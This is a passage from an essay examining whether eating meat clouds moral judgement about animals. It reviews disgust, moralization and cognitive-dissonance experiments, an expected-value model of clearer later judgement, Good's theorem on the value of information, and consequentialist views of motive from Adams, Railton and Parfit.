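Knowing the facts does not always help either. Leach and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Piazza and Loughnan told people that an animal was either intelligent or unintelligent. The information changed how much mind people saw in both pigs and tapirs. Their views on whether it was permissible to farm and eat the animal changed for tapirs, which they did not eat, but not for pigs. In this report's terms, the participants perceived the pig's intelligence well enough, and the failure was in their judgement.

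### A month with less meat

If eating meat distorts judgement, eating less of it should partly undo the distortion. In *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, Becker, Kozmér and colleagues (2022) followed 40 people who planned to give up meat for January 2021, most as part of Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to eat vegan for the month. Participants rated how disgusting they found pictures of ordinary cooked meat in December and again in February, and reported how much meat they had eaten.

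Only 11 of the 40 avoided meat altogether. The researchers had assumed that most people would, so they had to change their hypotheses and compare larger reductions with smaller ones instead. The more people had cut their meat intake, the more their disgust had grown, with a correlation of −.44 between change in intake and change in disgust. A second test, which measured how quickly people associated meat with words for "disgusting", showed no such relationship.

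This is a correlation in a small group of volunteers, without a control group that ate as usual. At the start, the participants found meat much more disgusting than an earlier and larger sample of omnivores and occasional meat eaters had, so they were probably already part of the way to giving it up. Disgust could also have led them to eat less meat. One participant mentioned watching a video of a piece of meat twitching as it was cut, and someone who sees that in the first week of January may well eat less meat for the rest of the month.

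Becker and colleagues nevertheless favour the explanation that eating less meat increases disgust, and some other evidence supports it. They cite a survey of 104 vegetarians by Paul Rozin and colleagues, in which 53% said they now avoided meat because it was disgusting, but only 14.4% said disgust had been one of their original reasons. These vegetarians were recalling their original motives, sometimes years later, but the gap is large. Becker and colleagues propose that people may have an inborn disgust at all meat, which they learn to suppress for the kinds they eat. People who stop eating meat would then no longer need to suppress it.

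On that theory, the change has little to do with morality. Disgust can be a moral emotion, but people also feel it towards unfamiliar food, and someone can find meat disgusting without having learned anything about animals. Nobody asked Becker's participants what they thought about animals, so they may have been beginning the slow change of feeling that Marcus Abramovitch described, or they may just have lost their taste for meat.

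### Changing one's mind before one's diet

People can also come to see meat as a moral issue without giving it up first. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies that tracked this. One followed students at the University of Toronto through an introductory psychology course whose professor often talked about animal suffering and the intelligence of farm animals. The course was compulsory for psychology students, so few of them would have chosen it out of concern for animals.

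The researchers asked the students at the beginning, middle and end of term how much they saw eating meat as a moral issue. Of the 135 who answered all three times, 48 came to see it as more of a moral issue and 47 hardly changed. The other 40 held strong moral views about it throughout.

The next study followed 239 American meat eaters recruited by a survey company. Over about a month, they watched three sets of videos about the suffering of farm animals and answered four questionnaires. Moral concern about meat rose in 57 of them, stayed level in 46 and fell in 136. Feinberg and colleagues thought that the people whose concern fell were reacting against the pressure. But the fall was slight, about 0.05 of a point from one questionnaire to the next, compared with 0.41 for those whose concern rose.

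Participants in this study did not have to change what they ate. Those whose moral concern rose were also more willing at the end to eat less meat or become vegetarian, which suggests that their judgement changed first and their conduct followed. There is reason for caution because the researchers sorted people into groups by how their answers had changed, so a rise in one group and a fall in another is to be expected. They also had no comparison group that watched videos about something else.

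The best predictors of a change were the guilt, disgust or anger people felt when they thought about eating meat, and seeing a connection between meat and moral principles they already held. People who found meat tastier were less likely to come to see it as a moral issue, which fits Aristotle's distrust of pleasure. But this finding is about liking meat rather than eating it, and people can still like meat years after giving it up.

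These results are consistent with the idea that conduct affects judgement, because judgement can have many causes. But they also suggest an alternative for Kwa. If he wants to take animals more seriously, he could watch a few documentaries without changing what he eats. Judging by these numbers, that would have a real effect on about one meat eater in four. A month-long study cannot show whether the effect would last through a few hundred more meals containing meat.

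### Dissonance and the essay experiments

Most of these psychologists explain their results by cognitive dissonance. In Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, people feel discomfort when they notice a conflict between two of their beliefs, or between a belief and something they have done. They reduce the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. They can't undo a past action, so they often change the belief. Bastian and colleagues use a later version of the theory, in which the discomfort arises because the conflict gets in the way of acting. A student who cares about cows and is about to eat roast beef can eat more comfortably once he has decided that cows have little mental life.

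In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on a very dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more than those paid $20 did. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the students paid only $1 had to find some other way to make sense of what they had said.

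Later researchers came to think that free choice was essential. If someone forces me to argue for a view I reject, I can blame him and keep my opinion. Psychologists therefore often ask people to write an essay against their own view, and stress to only some of them that they are free to refuse. The theory predicts that people who feel free will change their attitudes more.

Vaidis and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being told the choice was theirs, some wrote one without being given a choice, and some freely wrote about a neutral subject. Having a choice made no significant difference to attitudes, but people who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who had written about a neutral subject.

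This result supports the general claim behind the worry about clouding, that doing something can change what a person thinks, and it comes from far more people than all the meat experiments combined. But it weakens the usual explanation. An essay writer has to come up with arguments, and some of them may persuade him without his feeling any discomfort.

The evidence for discomfort is weak in the meat experiments too. In the roast beef study, students who expected to eat meat did not report significantly more negative feelings than those who expected apples. Students who had lowered their ratings of the animal more did report slightly less negative feeling (r = −.19). Bastian and colleagues argued that they would not expect an overall difference, because students had a chance to relieve their discomfort before they were asked about it. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test,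 since it would fit whether or not students reported feeling bad. Tan and colleagues also tested whether lower ratings went with less negative feeling and found no significant link.

If the classic theory is right, Kwa's nutritional reasons for eating meat should partly protect his moral judgement, because someone who feels he has little choice has less to justify. The 39-laboratory result removes much of the reason to expect that protection. Without it, conscripts and recruits who go through hazing might also come to approve of what others made them do.

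If people mainly persuade themselves by arguing, then defending meat-eating may distort a person's moral judgement more than eating meat does. Kwa would then be at fairly low risk, since he conceded that animals matter and kept his defence to a few lines. But this is a guess from experiments on essays, and none of the studies of meat compared people who argue about their diet with people who just eat.

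### Whether small wrongs lead to large ones

Experiments on dishonesty have also tested whether doing a little wrong makes it easier to do more. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave people repeated chances to cheat. People cheated more when the temptation grew gradually from round to round than when they met a large temptation suddenly. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards do not apply. Someone who has excused a small lie can use the same excuse for a slightly bigger one.

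*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) reports four experiments with a bribery game. People were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so straight away than when they worked up to it through minor ones. Neither the size of the payoff nor people's evaluations of the acts explained the difference.

The tasks were different, and that may account for the conflict. A person who cheats a little on a test can still tell himself he is honest. In the bribery game, a player who went straight to the serious offence had only one decision to justify, while a player who got there by steps had to justify each of them. Whatever explains them, the conflicting results are a reason not to treat the slippery slope as a general law. One official may accept small favours and gradually stop noticing them, while another may turn them down for years and then take one enormous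 bribe.

Both sets of experiments also mainly measured what people did next. A person can cheat more in the third round because his standards have slipped, or because he has noticed that nobody is checking, in which case his moral judgement may not have changed. Welsh and colleagues did measure excuses, which are closer to the question here, but excusing one's own cheating is much narrower than a general decline in moral judgement.

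### How long, how far and how accurately

The students waiting for roast beef rated an animal within minutes of learning what they would eat. If their ratings went back up after lunch, the practical advice would simply be to avoid making important decisions about animals just before a meal. Bastian and colleagues suggest that repeated experiences like this might add up over a lifetime, until a person sees farm animals as nearly mindless and no longer feels any conflict. They mention butchers and farmers as likely cases. Kwa would need this to be true, and it is plausible, but it is speculation. The longest study of reduced meat eating described here lasted about a month and measured disgust.

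It is also unclear how far the effect spreads. The people who ate dried beef felt less moral concern for animals in general, so it may extend beyond the species eaten. But the meat eaters who closed windows with information about pigs were willing to read about dogs, which suggests a narrow effect more than a general loss of moral sensitivity. A narrow effect would matter a great deal to somebody choosing between a charity for hens and a charity for people, but much less to somebody choosing between two malaria charities. None of the experiments on meat asked participants about a choice so unrelated to food.

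Nobody knows the correct score for a cow's mind, and the questionnaires asked about wishes and planning as well as pain and hunger. Vegetarians gave cows and sheep about 5.1 out of 7, while Australian meat eaters gave them about 4.3 even before any mention of slaughter. The meat eaters' scores could be too low or the vegetarians' too high. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that vegetarians may have their own motive to emphasise the minds of animals they think people exploit.

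There is still something wrong with a rating that falls because the rater expects to eat beef. The students who expected roast beef had learned nothing about cows that the apple group had not, so the difference between the groups cannot have been a response to evidence about cows. A lower rating might happen to be closer to the truth, but over many such judgements, a person whose ratings shift in this way will probably be less accurate than someone whose ratings stay the same. This is the best reason in the experimental literature for calling the change a loss of clarity and not just a change of opinion, though it comes from one study of 120 students.

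A better experiment is feasible. Becker and colleagues had assumed that hardly anyone would let a researcher decide whether they ate meat, but they report that Piazza and colleagues have since randomly assigned people either to pledge to eat no meat for 28 days or to carry on as normal. A similar trial could test participants some months later on questions with known answers, such as what pigs can learn, and on moral problems unrelated to food. If the meat-free group did better only on the questions about pigs, Kwa would have a reason to change his diet before advising an animal charity, but little reason to do so before choosing most other careers.

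## The expected value of judging more clearly later

If eating meat slightly distorts how people judge animals, someone choosing a diet still needs to know whether the distortion is worth avoiding. It might matter a great deal to a person who will spend a career allocating money among charities, and hardly at all to one who won't. An expected value calculation is a way to work this out, but nobody has measured most of the quantities, so it is useful mainly for finding out which of them the answer depends on.

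### A simple model

An agent who will later face a decision, such as which charity to support, has some chance q of judging it correctly. If judging wrongly would lose an amount L, the expected loss is (1 − q) × L. An action today that raises q by a small amount, Δq, reduces the expected loss by Δq × L. If N later decisions depend on the same judgement, the total reduction is N × Δq × L, where L is now the average loss. This holds even if the mistakes would occur together, as they would if one false belief about hens made all N decisions wrong.

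The action also has a direct effect, d, and a cost, c, in inconvenience, health or lost work. Its total value is:

d − c + N × Δq × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diet does one unit of direct good for animals (d = 1) and burdens the person who adopts it by three units (c = 3). She will make 20 decisions that depend on how she judges animals, and each wrong one will lose 50 units on average. If the diet raises her chance of judging correctly by one percentage point, the improvement is worth 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10 units, and the total is 1 − 3 + 10 = +8. If it raises her chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the improvement is worth 1 unit and the total is −1. The total is zero at 0.2 percentage points.

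| Assumptions | Total if Δq = 1% | Total if Δq = 0.1% | Break-even Δq |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +8 | −1 | 0.2% |
| Direct effect doubled (d = 2) | +9 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Cost doubled (c = 6) | +5 | −4 | 0.5% |
| Later decisions doubled (N = 40) | +18 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Only two later decisions (N = 2) | −1 | −1.9 | 2% |

N, Δq and L are multiplied together, so a factor-of-two error in any of them has the same effect on the answer. She can roughly count her later decisions and guess what is at stake in them, but Δq could easily be ten times larger or smaller than she thinks, or negative if the diet makes her judgement worse, so most of the uncertainty in the answer comes from Δq. The experiments don't give a value for it, because a drop of a fifth of a point in how much mind people see in a cow can't be converted into a number of wrong decisions. Using Δq also assumes that there is a correct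 judgement to get closer to, which is harder to define if the diet changes her values.

She doesn't need to know Δq exactly, since only its expected value enters the formula. Suppose she thinks the diet will either raise her chance of judging correctly by 1% or do nothing. She should adopt it if she thinks the improvement is more than 20% likely. If she also sees a 5% chance that the diet will make her judgement worse by the same amount, the threshold rises to 25%.

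Multiplying Δq by an average loss can overstate the expected loss, because a small distortion mostly changes close decisions, where mistakes do little harm. Suppose a donor underrates a charity for hens by 5%. She will wrongly reject it only if it is less than about 5% better than the alternative, and then she loses less than 5% of the good her money could have done. Halving the distortion halves both the range of decisions it can change and the largest possible loss from each mistake, so it cuts the expected loss to roughly a quarter. L should therefore be the average loss in the decisions that the distortion would change, which may be far below 50.

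This applies more to distortions of judgement than to failures of perception. A donor who never thinks of hens leaves the hen charity off her list instead of underrating it by 5%, and she can lose any amount of value as a result. The argument for protecting one's later judgement is therefore much stronger if the danger is failing to notice things than if it is giving them slightly too little weight.

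### Good's theorem and its exceptions

On the account so far, an influence on judgement can have negative value, but a well-known theorem seems to rule this out when the influence is information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

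Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives a simple example. Two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win tomorrow. You can bet on either, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong, or you can keep your money. Each bet has an expected value of −50 cents, so you should keep your money. But suppose A has a three-quarters chance of winning in rain, and B has the same chance in sunshine. If you can hear an accurate weather forecast first, you can bet on the favoured horse, with an expected value of 25 cents.

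The general proof compares two ways of choosing. For every possible act and every result the evidence could have, multiply the probability of the result by the expected value of the act given that result. Call this number f(j, k) for act j and result k. An agent who looks first can choose the best act for each result separately. An agent who doesn't look has to choose a single act and accept its score under every result. The first agent can always do at least as well, because she could choose that same act every time:

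Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Otherwise looking first is strictly better.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not change the situation or the available acts. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. In Skyrms's examples, this condition fails for a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of the evidence, and for a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then picks the worst option. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, go further and argue that the theorem may be false. In their view, gathering evidence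 before acting is rational only when it is a way of making the agent's act depend on the answer to a question.

Neth's paper is about the assumption that the agent is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly. I will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss at the same odds as the horse race or keep her money. I offer to show her the first toss. It has no bearing on the second, so if she reasons well she will ignore it. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become convinced that tails is due after heads. She would then make a bet with an expected value of −50 cents. Seeing the toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so if ε is 10%, she should pay up to 5 cents to avoid seeing it.

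Information can be worth avoiding even when it is relevant. In Neth's second example the coin may be biased, so after one head Ann should think another has a two-thirds chance. Now she can also choose between a modest bet, which wins or loses $1, and a reckless one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she reasons well after seeing the toss, she makes the modest bet, worth a third of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90% sure, the point at which the two bets look equally good, she makes the reckless bet, which by her current estimate is worth −$2. If ε is her chance of overreacting, the value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds one in seven. If she thought she had an even chance of overreacting, she should pay up to 83 cents not to look.

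All of this applies to Ann if she thinks she might reason badly, and most people have good evidence that they might. Teachers hide students' names when they grade for the same reason. Ann saves money by treating her own future mistakes as fixed facts, like the weather, though philosophers disagree about whether someone may do this.

Free information can't hurt an ordinary agent, because she can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that it can hurt a very cautious agent, who cannot settle on one set of probabilities and judges each option by the lowest expected value it might have, but only if she has to act on it. Someone who eats beef cannot simply decide to disregard what the meal does to her view of cows, particularly if she doesn't notice the effect.

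A meal of beef is more like the fair coin than the biased one, because the eater learns nothing about cows from it. On this reasoning, any distortion of his judgement is a loss with no useful evidence to offset it, and the case for the meal has to rest on taste, nutrition and convenience, which the formula already includes in c.

A meat eater could also use Neth's argument to avoid documentaries about farms, on the grounds that he might overreact to them. Sometimes that would be reasonable, since film-makers choose their footage to persuade. But Ann can rely on the present probabilities she uses to calculate her losses, because nothing has yet distorted them. If the meat eater's habits have already distorted his view of animals, what he calls an overreaction may be the correct reaction. He should be more suspicious of his wish to avoid the film than Ann is of her wish not to see the coin.

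### Vinding's argument

Magnus Vinding, in *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products*, argues that consequentialists go wrong by counting only the animals a person eats. He also counts the money given to an industry that lobbies against concern for animals, the example set for others, and the harm to human health from new diseases and antibiotic resistance. But he writes that for a consequentialist trying to think clearly about how to use her resources, the influence on her own thinking "may be the most important reason not to consume animal products".

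Vinding's argument starts from common sense, which suggests that we can't think clearly about the moral status of a group while we are eating its members. He adds that our ancestors probably benefited from giving little moral status to the animals they ate, and he cites experiments by Bastian, Bratanova, Loughnan and their colleagues. Loughnan's participants showed less concern for animals in general after eating beef, so the effect might extend to wild animals. There are so many wild animals that neglecting them could be a very large mistake. Someone who thinks her own judgement is unaffected may be mistaken, since many people wrongly think they are better than average.

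Vinding overstates the evidence when he calls the effect well documented, because the shifts were small and researchers measured them within minutes. The evolutionary argument is a guess. Still, his conclusion needs less support than it seems to, because the direct effect is so small. In the invented case above, the effect on judgement exceeds the direct effect once Δq passes 0.1%.

But the most important reason for an action can be too weak to justify it. If Δq were 0.15%, the effect on judgement would be worth 1.5 units and the direct effect 1, so Vinding would be right that the effect on judgement matters more. Together they would be worth 2.5 units, which is less than the action's downside of 3. He could answer that his other reasons make up the difference, and that may be true for some people.

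His conclusion also applies mostly to the people he addresses. Someone who advises foundations on which causes to fund may have a very large N × L, while a bus driver who gives £100 a year to the local hospice has one close to zero. It is odd that this reason to avoid meat applies so much more to the adviser than to the driver, but so does the reason to sleep well before work. The driver still has whatever reasons to avoid meat come from the animals themselves.

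Vinding also quotes the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, who argued that people who treat moral principles as rules of thumb will break them whenever their calculations allow it, and that self-interest can distort even sincere calculations. In this model, a person who likes chicken is likely to overestimate c and underestimate Δq, and changing either by a factor of two or three can reverse the answer. Vinding concludes that we should hold to fairly strict principles. A weaker conclusion is that someone who likes chicken should not trust a narrow result in favour of eating it.

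### Reasons found after the conclusion

In *Some thoughts on vegetarianism and veganism*, Richard Ngo (2022) called factory farming one of the worst ongoing moral atrocities, but felt confused about whether he should be vegan. He was no longer persuaded by the argument from the direct effects of his meals, because they were tiny compared with those of his career and donations. But he found other reasons to be vegan. A strict rule against taking part in atrocities is hard to argue oneself out of, and it strengthens a person's identity as someone who puts the state of the world first. A shared diet could also build trust among effective altruists, and might give them some moral authority if most people later came round to veganism.

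He worried about the order in which he had found these reasons. He had first taken veganism seriously because of an argument he now rejected, and he suspected that he could make equally good cases for a dozen other personal choices, about climate change, having children, prison reform and so on. He thought we might have to set a high threshold for such reasons to avoid being overwhelmed by moral commitments.

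Ngo's list doesn't quite include the effect on one's own judgement, though the point about identity comes close. His worry still applies to it. A reason found late can be true, but people who look for reasons usually find some whether or not the conclusion is true, so finding one is weak evidence. Kant's version of the argument partly answers this worry. He argued that cruelty to animals dulls compassion but accepted that people may kill animals for food, so he can't have invented the idea to defend vegetarianism.

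The worry about a dozen other sacrifices is harder to dismiss. Jack Ryan, replying to Ngo's post, parodied Jonas Vollmer's claim that it seemed harder to see animals as sentient beings while eating meat. Ryan asked why one shouldn't say instead that it is harder to see the importance of future beings while wasting time on eating non-meat. He thought being vegan took time he could have spent helping future generations, and that he was choosing to ignore this.

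Ryan is partly right. A committed vegan does have a motive to underestimate the diet's drawbacks for her. But that mistake mainly affects one decision, whether to stay vegan. A meat eater has a motive to underestimate how much animals matter, and that belief can affect every later choice between helping animals and helping people. The argument about later judgement is therefore stronger when a habit gives someone a motive to get a question wrong and many of her important decisions depend on the answer.

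Some other sacrifices pass this test. A climate adviser who loves flying, or a housing official who owns six rented flats, has a similar reason to worry. Whether to have children seems a poor fit, unless someone can say which later judgements it would distort and in which direction. So the argument generalises, but to different sacrifices for different people, and few people would have to make the whole dozen.

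Ngo's high threshold still makes sense. If a person makes rough estimates for a dozen sacrifices and accepts those that come out ahead, she will tend to accept the ones she has overestimated. She could allow for this by requiring, say, twice the break-even Δq. That conflicts with the advice that follows from Mayerfeld, since a chicken lover's estimates are probably too low. Someone who has already talked herself into several austere commitments should worry more about overestimating, while someone who has never given up anything should worry more about underestimating.

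### Whether a gain in productivity is worth more

A reply to JackM's post argued that for a person doing important altruistic work, anything that improves productivity or prioritisation by 1% is vastly more important than going vegan. The commenter anticipated the objection that she could do both, and responded that in practice there are dozens of 1% improvements she hasn't made yet, and it makes no sense to put personal veganism ahead of them.

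This is a strong objection to going vegan for its direct effect. But clearer judgement is supposed to help people choose better priorities, so a 1% gain in productivity should be compared with a 1% gain in judgement. In the invented case, suppose the rest of the person's career is worth 1,000 units, the same amount she would lose by getting all 20 decisions wrong. Working 1% more productively is then worth 10 units, and so is a 1% better chance of judging correctly.

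Michael St Jules, replying to Ryan, compared the risk of giving animals too little weight with the risk of being slightly less productive because vegan food takes more time. He thought the first was more likely to leave someone working on the wrong cause, and that this could matter more than the small loss of productivity. Suppose one cause is ten times as valuable as another, and a person has a 50% chance of choosing the better one. On average, their work is worth 55% of what it could be. Raising that chance to 51% raises the average to 55.9%, an improvement of about 1.6%, which is more than they would gain by being 1% more productive. St Jules added that his conclusion wasn't obvious and that the effect could go the other way, because going vegan might lead someone to give too little weight to the far future or to things that are hard to measure.

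The objection is most persuasive about cost. If her career is worth 1,000 units, a cost of 3 is only 0.3% of it, or about seven minutes of a 40-hour week. Many people would lose more time than that just planning meals. One effective altruist who spent a year as a vegan felt hungry, irritable and mentally slow for most of it, and guessed that this reduced their productivity by as much as 30%, or around 18 hours a week. With c at 300, the diet would have to raise the chance of judging correctly by almost 30%, and the experiments found no effect close to that size. Kwa may be in a similar but milder position.

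For other people the diet is only a small burden, and the objection then depends on what they would do with the time they saved. Michael Plant, commenting under Ngo's post, imagined a medieval king who kicks people in his way and says the harm is negligible compared with the good he does. Even if the king is right, kicking people does not help him do good. Vollmer replied that not kicking people saves time, whereas avoiding animal products often takes time. Another commenter, antimonyanthony, doubted that he would spend any time and money he saved by not being vegan on altruistic work. If he would spend the time watching television, the diet takes no time from his career, and it only has to be worth more than the television.

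Kwa's rule about chicken avoids the objection in a different way. Following it is almost no burden to him, so its direct benefit is enough to make it worthwhile, as long as it doesn't make his judgement worse. We therefore can't infer from his keeping the rule whether it improves his moral clarity.

### Cheaper ways to judge clearly

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that most purchases of animal products are unjustified, but he makes them anyway. He compares this to staying up too late playing computer games, a real mistake that may not be worth the effort of correcting. He has given more than $10,000 to animal welfare and thinks this matters far more than his diet. He advises people to keep eating the occasional burger if they must, but not to let the discomfort persuade them that animals don't matter.

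Another effective altruist made a similar case for tolerating inconsistency. A person who believes that daily running would be good for her, but knows she won't do it, can admit that she falls short. It would be silly to decide instead that running isn't healthy, tempting as that may be, and it is no better to change her moral beliefs to suit her habits.

If this works, it considerably weakens the case for the diet, because she should count only the clarity that the diet adds beyond what she could get with less sacrifice. Suppose the diet would improve her judgement by 1% and Chappell's resolution would improve it by 0.9% with no sacrifice. The diet is worth 8 units, as before, and the resolution is worth 9. She should choose the diet only if it improves her judgement by at least 0.2 percentage points more than the resolution does.

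Chappell's method fits the theory of cognitive dissonance well. People who lower their opinion of animals to make their own conduct look acceptable no longer need to do so once they accept that it is wrong. Chappell has also said in public that his meals are unjustified, which helps because he would now be embarrassed to discover that cows feel very little. But nobody seems to have tested the method, and resolving not to be influenced may not be enough. Most of the doctors who accepted drug companies' hospitality were sure that it did not affect them. If part of the effect comes from thinking of cows as food, it could persist in someone who feels no conflict.

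The method also helps judgement more than perception. Whenever the question comes up, Chappell can refuse to believe that hens don't matter, but this refusal doesn't remind him to consider the question. Marcus Abramovitch's meals remind him of it several times a day. Regular donations to animal charities might remind Chappell too, though less often.

She could also correct for the distortion in her calculations. If she thinks that eating meat makes her give animals 20% too little weight, she can raise their weight and keep eating meat. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, offer some support for this. They extend Good's result from learning about the world to clarifying one's own values, and show that further clarification is worthwhile as long as the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks. Their proof requires that a person value an option now exactly as much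 as she expects to value it after thinking more carefully. If she expects careful thought to make hens seem more important, she should already give them more weight.

This can't fully replace a change of diet. London and Mohseni limit their result to people who are working out more precisely what they already care about. They exclude experiences that transform what a person cares about, and a year without meat might be one. She also needs to know roughly how far off her judgement is, and she is using that same judgement to estimate it. She can also only adjust the weight of options she has noticed.

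Vollmer suggested a middle course. He used to eat a lot of meat, and he began to treat animals as morally relevant only after he stopped. He guessed that having gone vegan at some point in one's life probably matters much more than being vegan now, though he wasn't confident of it. If he is right, the woman in the invented case could keep to the diet for a tenth of the time and still get the whole improvement in her judgement. The diet's direct effect and its burden on her would both fall to a tenth, so the break-even Δq would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Ryan, who was still vegan, predicted that he would not lose his concern for animals if he gave up the diet, which fits Vollmer's guess but is only a prediction. A trial of a few months would at least show her how much hunger and lost work the diet causes her, which she can measure much more easily than Δq.

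## Consequentialist accounts of character and the charge of self-indulgence

A consequentialist has reason to care about her own character because character affects outcomes. A woman who feels for hens will probably vote, donate and argue differently from one who doesn't, and she may do so for decades. The calculations about later judgement included one such effect. Several philosophers have asked more generally which motives and feelings are best to have, and found that the best motives sometimes lead a person to do the wrong thing.

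### The best motives and the best act

Utilitarians are consequentialists who think the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, which many of them equate with happiness. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Robert Adams (1976) applied this standard directly to motives. He described a view on which one pattern of motivation is morally better than another if it is more useful, and a morally perfect person would have the most useful desires a human being can have. Adams thought that caring above all about maximising happiness would usually be a mistake.

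His example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack meant to spend the morning there but stays all day, because he wants to see nearly everything. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. He is now looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he enjoys less than the rest and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he left, but he stays. An act utilitarian, who judges each act by whether it produces the most happiness, has to say that Jack is acting wrongly.

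Yet if Jack cared enough about maximising happiness to leave on time, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. Suppose his absorption adds ten units of enjoyment to the day and staying the extra hours loses him three. He is then seven units better off with a motive that makes him stay too long. He would do better still if he were absorbed until four and then left, but Adams thought people anxious to squeeze out "the last drop of utility" tend to enjoy life less.

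An act utilitarian can't justify Jack's staying to look at the choir screen by counting his enjoyment of the rest of the cathedral as an effect of it. Looking at the screen doesn't cause that enjoyment, since both result from his frame of mind.

The same distinction matters for diet. Suppose a host offers a guest leftover chicken that would otherwise be thrown away, so that eating it would affect no hens. If eating it would dull the guest's judgement, an act utilitarian can count that as a consequence of the act. But suppose one chicken wing would not affect her judgement, and she refuses it because of a strong aversion that, on the whole, makes her a better advocate for animals. Then, like Jack, she has a good motive but acts slightly wastefully. Thomas Kwa claims that eating meat itself dulls judgement, so he can account for it by counting all the consequences, without a special theory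 of motives.

Adams also considered the objection that his theory adds nothing, because act utilitarians already have reason to cultivate useful motives. He imagined Martha, an overscrupulous utilitarian who knows that she and her friends would be happier if she took a stronger interest in particular things. She keeps trying to develop such interests but always fails, while Mary has had them all her life. Martha has done the best acts open to her, but a motive utilitarian has some reason to say that she has lived less well than Mary.

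Adams thought the most useful conscience would object strongly to gravely harmful acts and to being in a bad motivational state, but not to every small loss of happiness. It would still object to shoplifting and lying, even in cases that did little harm. He suggested that our duties might be only what such a conscience would demand, and called this view "conscience utilitarianism".

Adams didn't discuss meat, but eating a chicken dinner seems more like shoplifting than like lingering over a choir screen, because someone else bears the harm, the temptation comes often and excuses are easy to find. But a conscience that objected to every such dinner might not be the most useful one for Kwa to have, since he has trouble eating any other way and would find it a heavy burden. Adams was not convinced that any purely utilitarian theory of motives is correct.

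### Keeping a disposition that sometimes misfires

Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes two attentive husbands. John explains his attentiveness by saying that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows his wife's needs better than anyone. His wife might be hurt to hear this. Juan says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

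Juan may be what Railton called a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person is committed to living the life that in fact does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. Juan rarely acts for the sake of the best outcome, though he would live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible. Railton compared him to a competitive tennis player who plays better once he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. The player still wants to win, and would have gone back to his old approach if the new one hadn't worked.

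Useful dispositions sometimes lead to harmful acts. A man who trains himself to help immediately in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. He may still be right to train himself, because he would go wrong more often without the habit, and nobody can learn to act quickly only when it helps. Railton kept the ordinary consequentialist standard for acts, and by that standard the harmful act is wrong even though it came from a good disposition.

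A woman who refuses all meat to protect her judgement could say something similar. She will turn down leftover chicken and perhaps upset her grandmother at Christmas. She only has to think that the habit has better results overall than any other she could actually keep, even if not every refusal is for the best.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that consequentialists can evaluate anything that makes outcomes better or worse, including desires, beliefs and the climate. He used the term "pure do-gooders" for people disposed always to try to do whatever would make the outcome best. If everyone were like this, he thought, the outcome would probably be worse than if people had certain other motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on them.

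Consequentialism therefore implies that we should try to have motives that will sometimes lead us to do what it counts as wrong. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory. Its one ultimate aim is that outcomes be as good as possible, and a utilitarian regards avoiding wrong acts as only a means to that aim. He also gave a case meant to persuade people who are not utilitarians. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. Nearly everyone would agree that he should save his children, even though he will then act wrongly many times.

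Another of Parfit's arguments is closer to the worry about clouding. When people want to do something, they easily deceive themselves about its effects, and someone who wants a person dead may come to believe that the death would be for the best. Parfit concluded that we should be strongly disposed not to kill unless we think killing would make the outcome very much better. He made similar but weaker claims about deception and coercion. The argument may also apply to eating meat, though less strongly, since misjudging one dinner does far less harm than misjudging a killing.

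### Blameless wrongdoing

Parfit's Clare can either benefit her own child or give a much greater benefit to a stranger, and she benefits her child because she loves him. Clare is a consequentialist, and she believes that she acted wrongly and could have done otherwise if she had wanted to. But she believes that the world would be worse if she stopped loving her child, so it would be wrong to get rid of that love. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. Clare's act is wrong, but she isn't a bad person and has no reason to feel remorse.

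He extended this to a case in which she saves her child's life instead of the lives of several strangers. It might be better if parents' love switched off whenever more lives were at stake, but people can't control their love that precisely.

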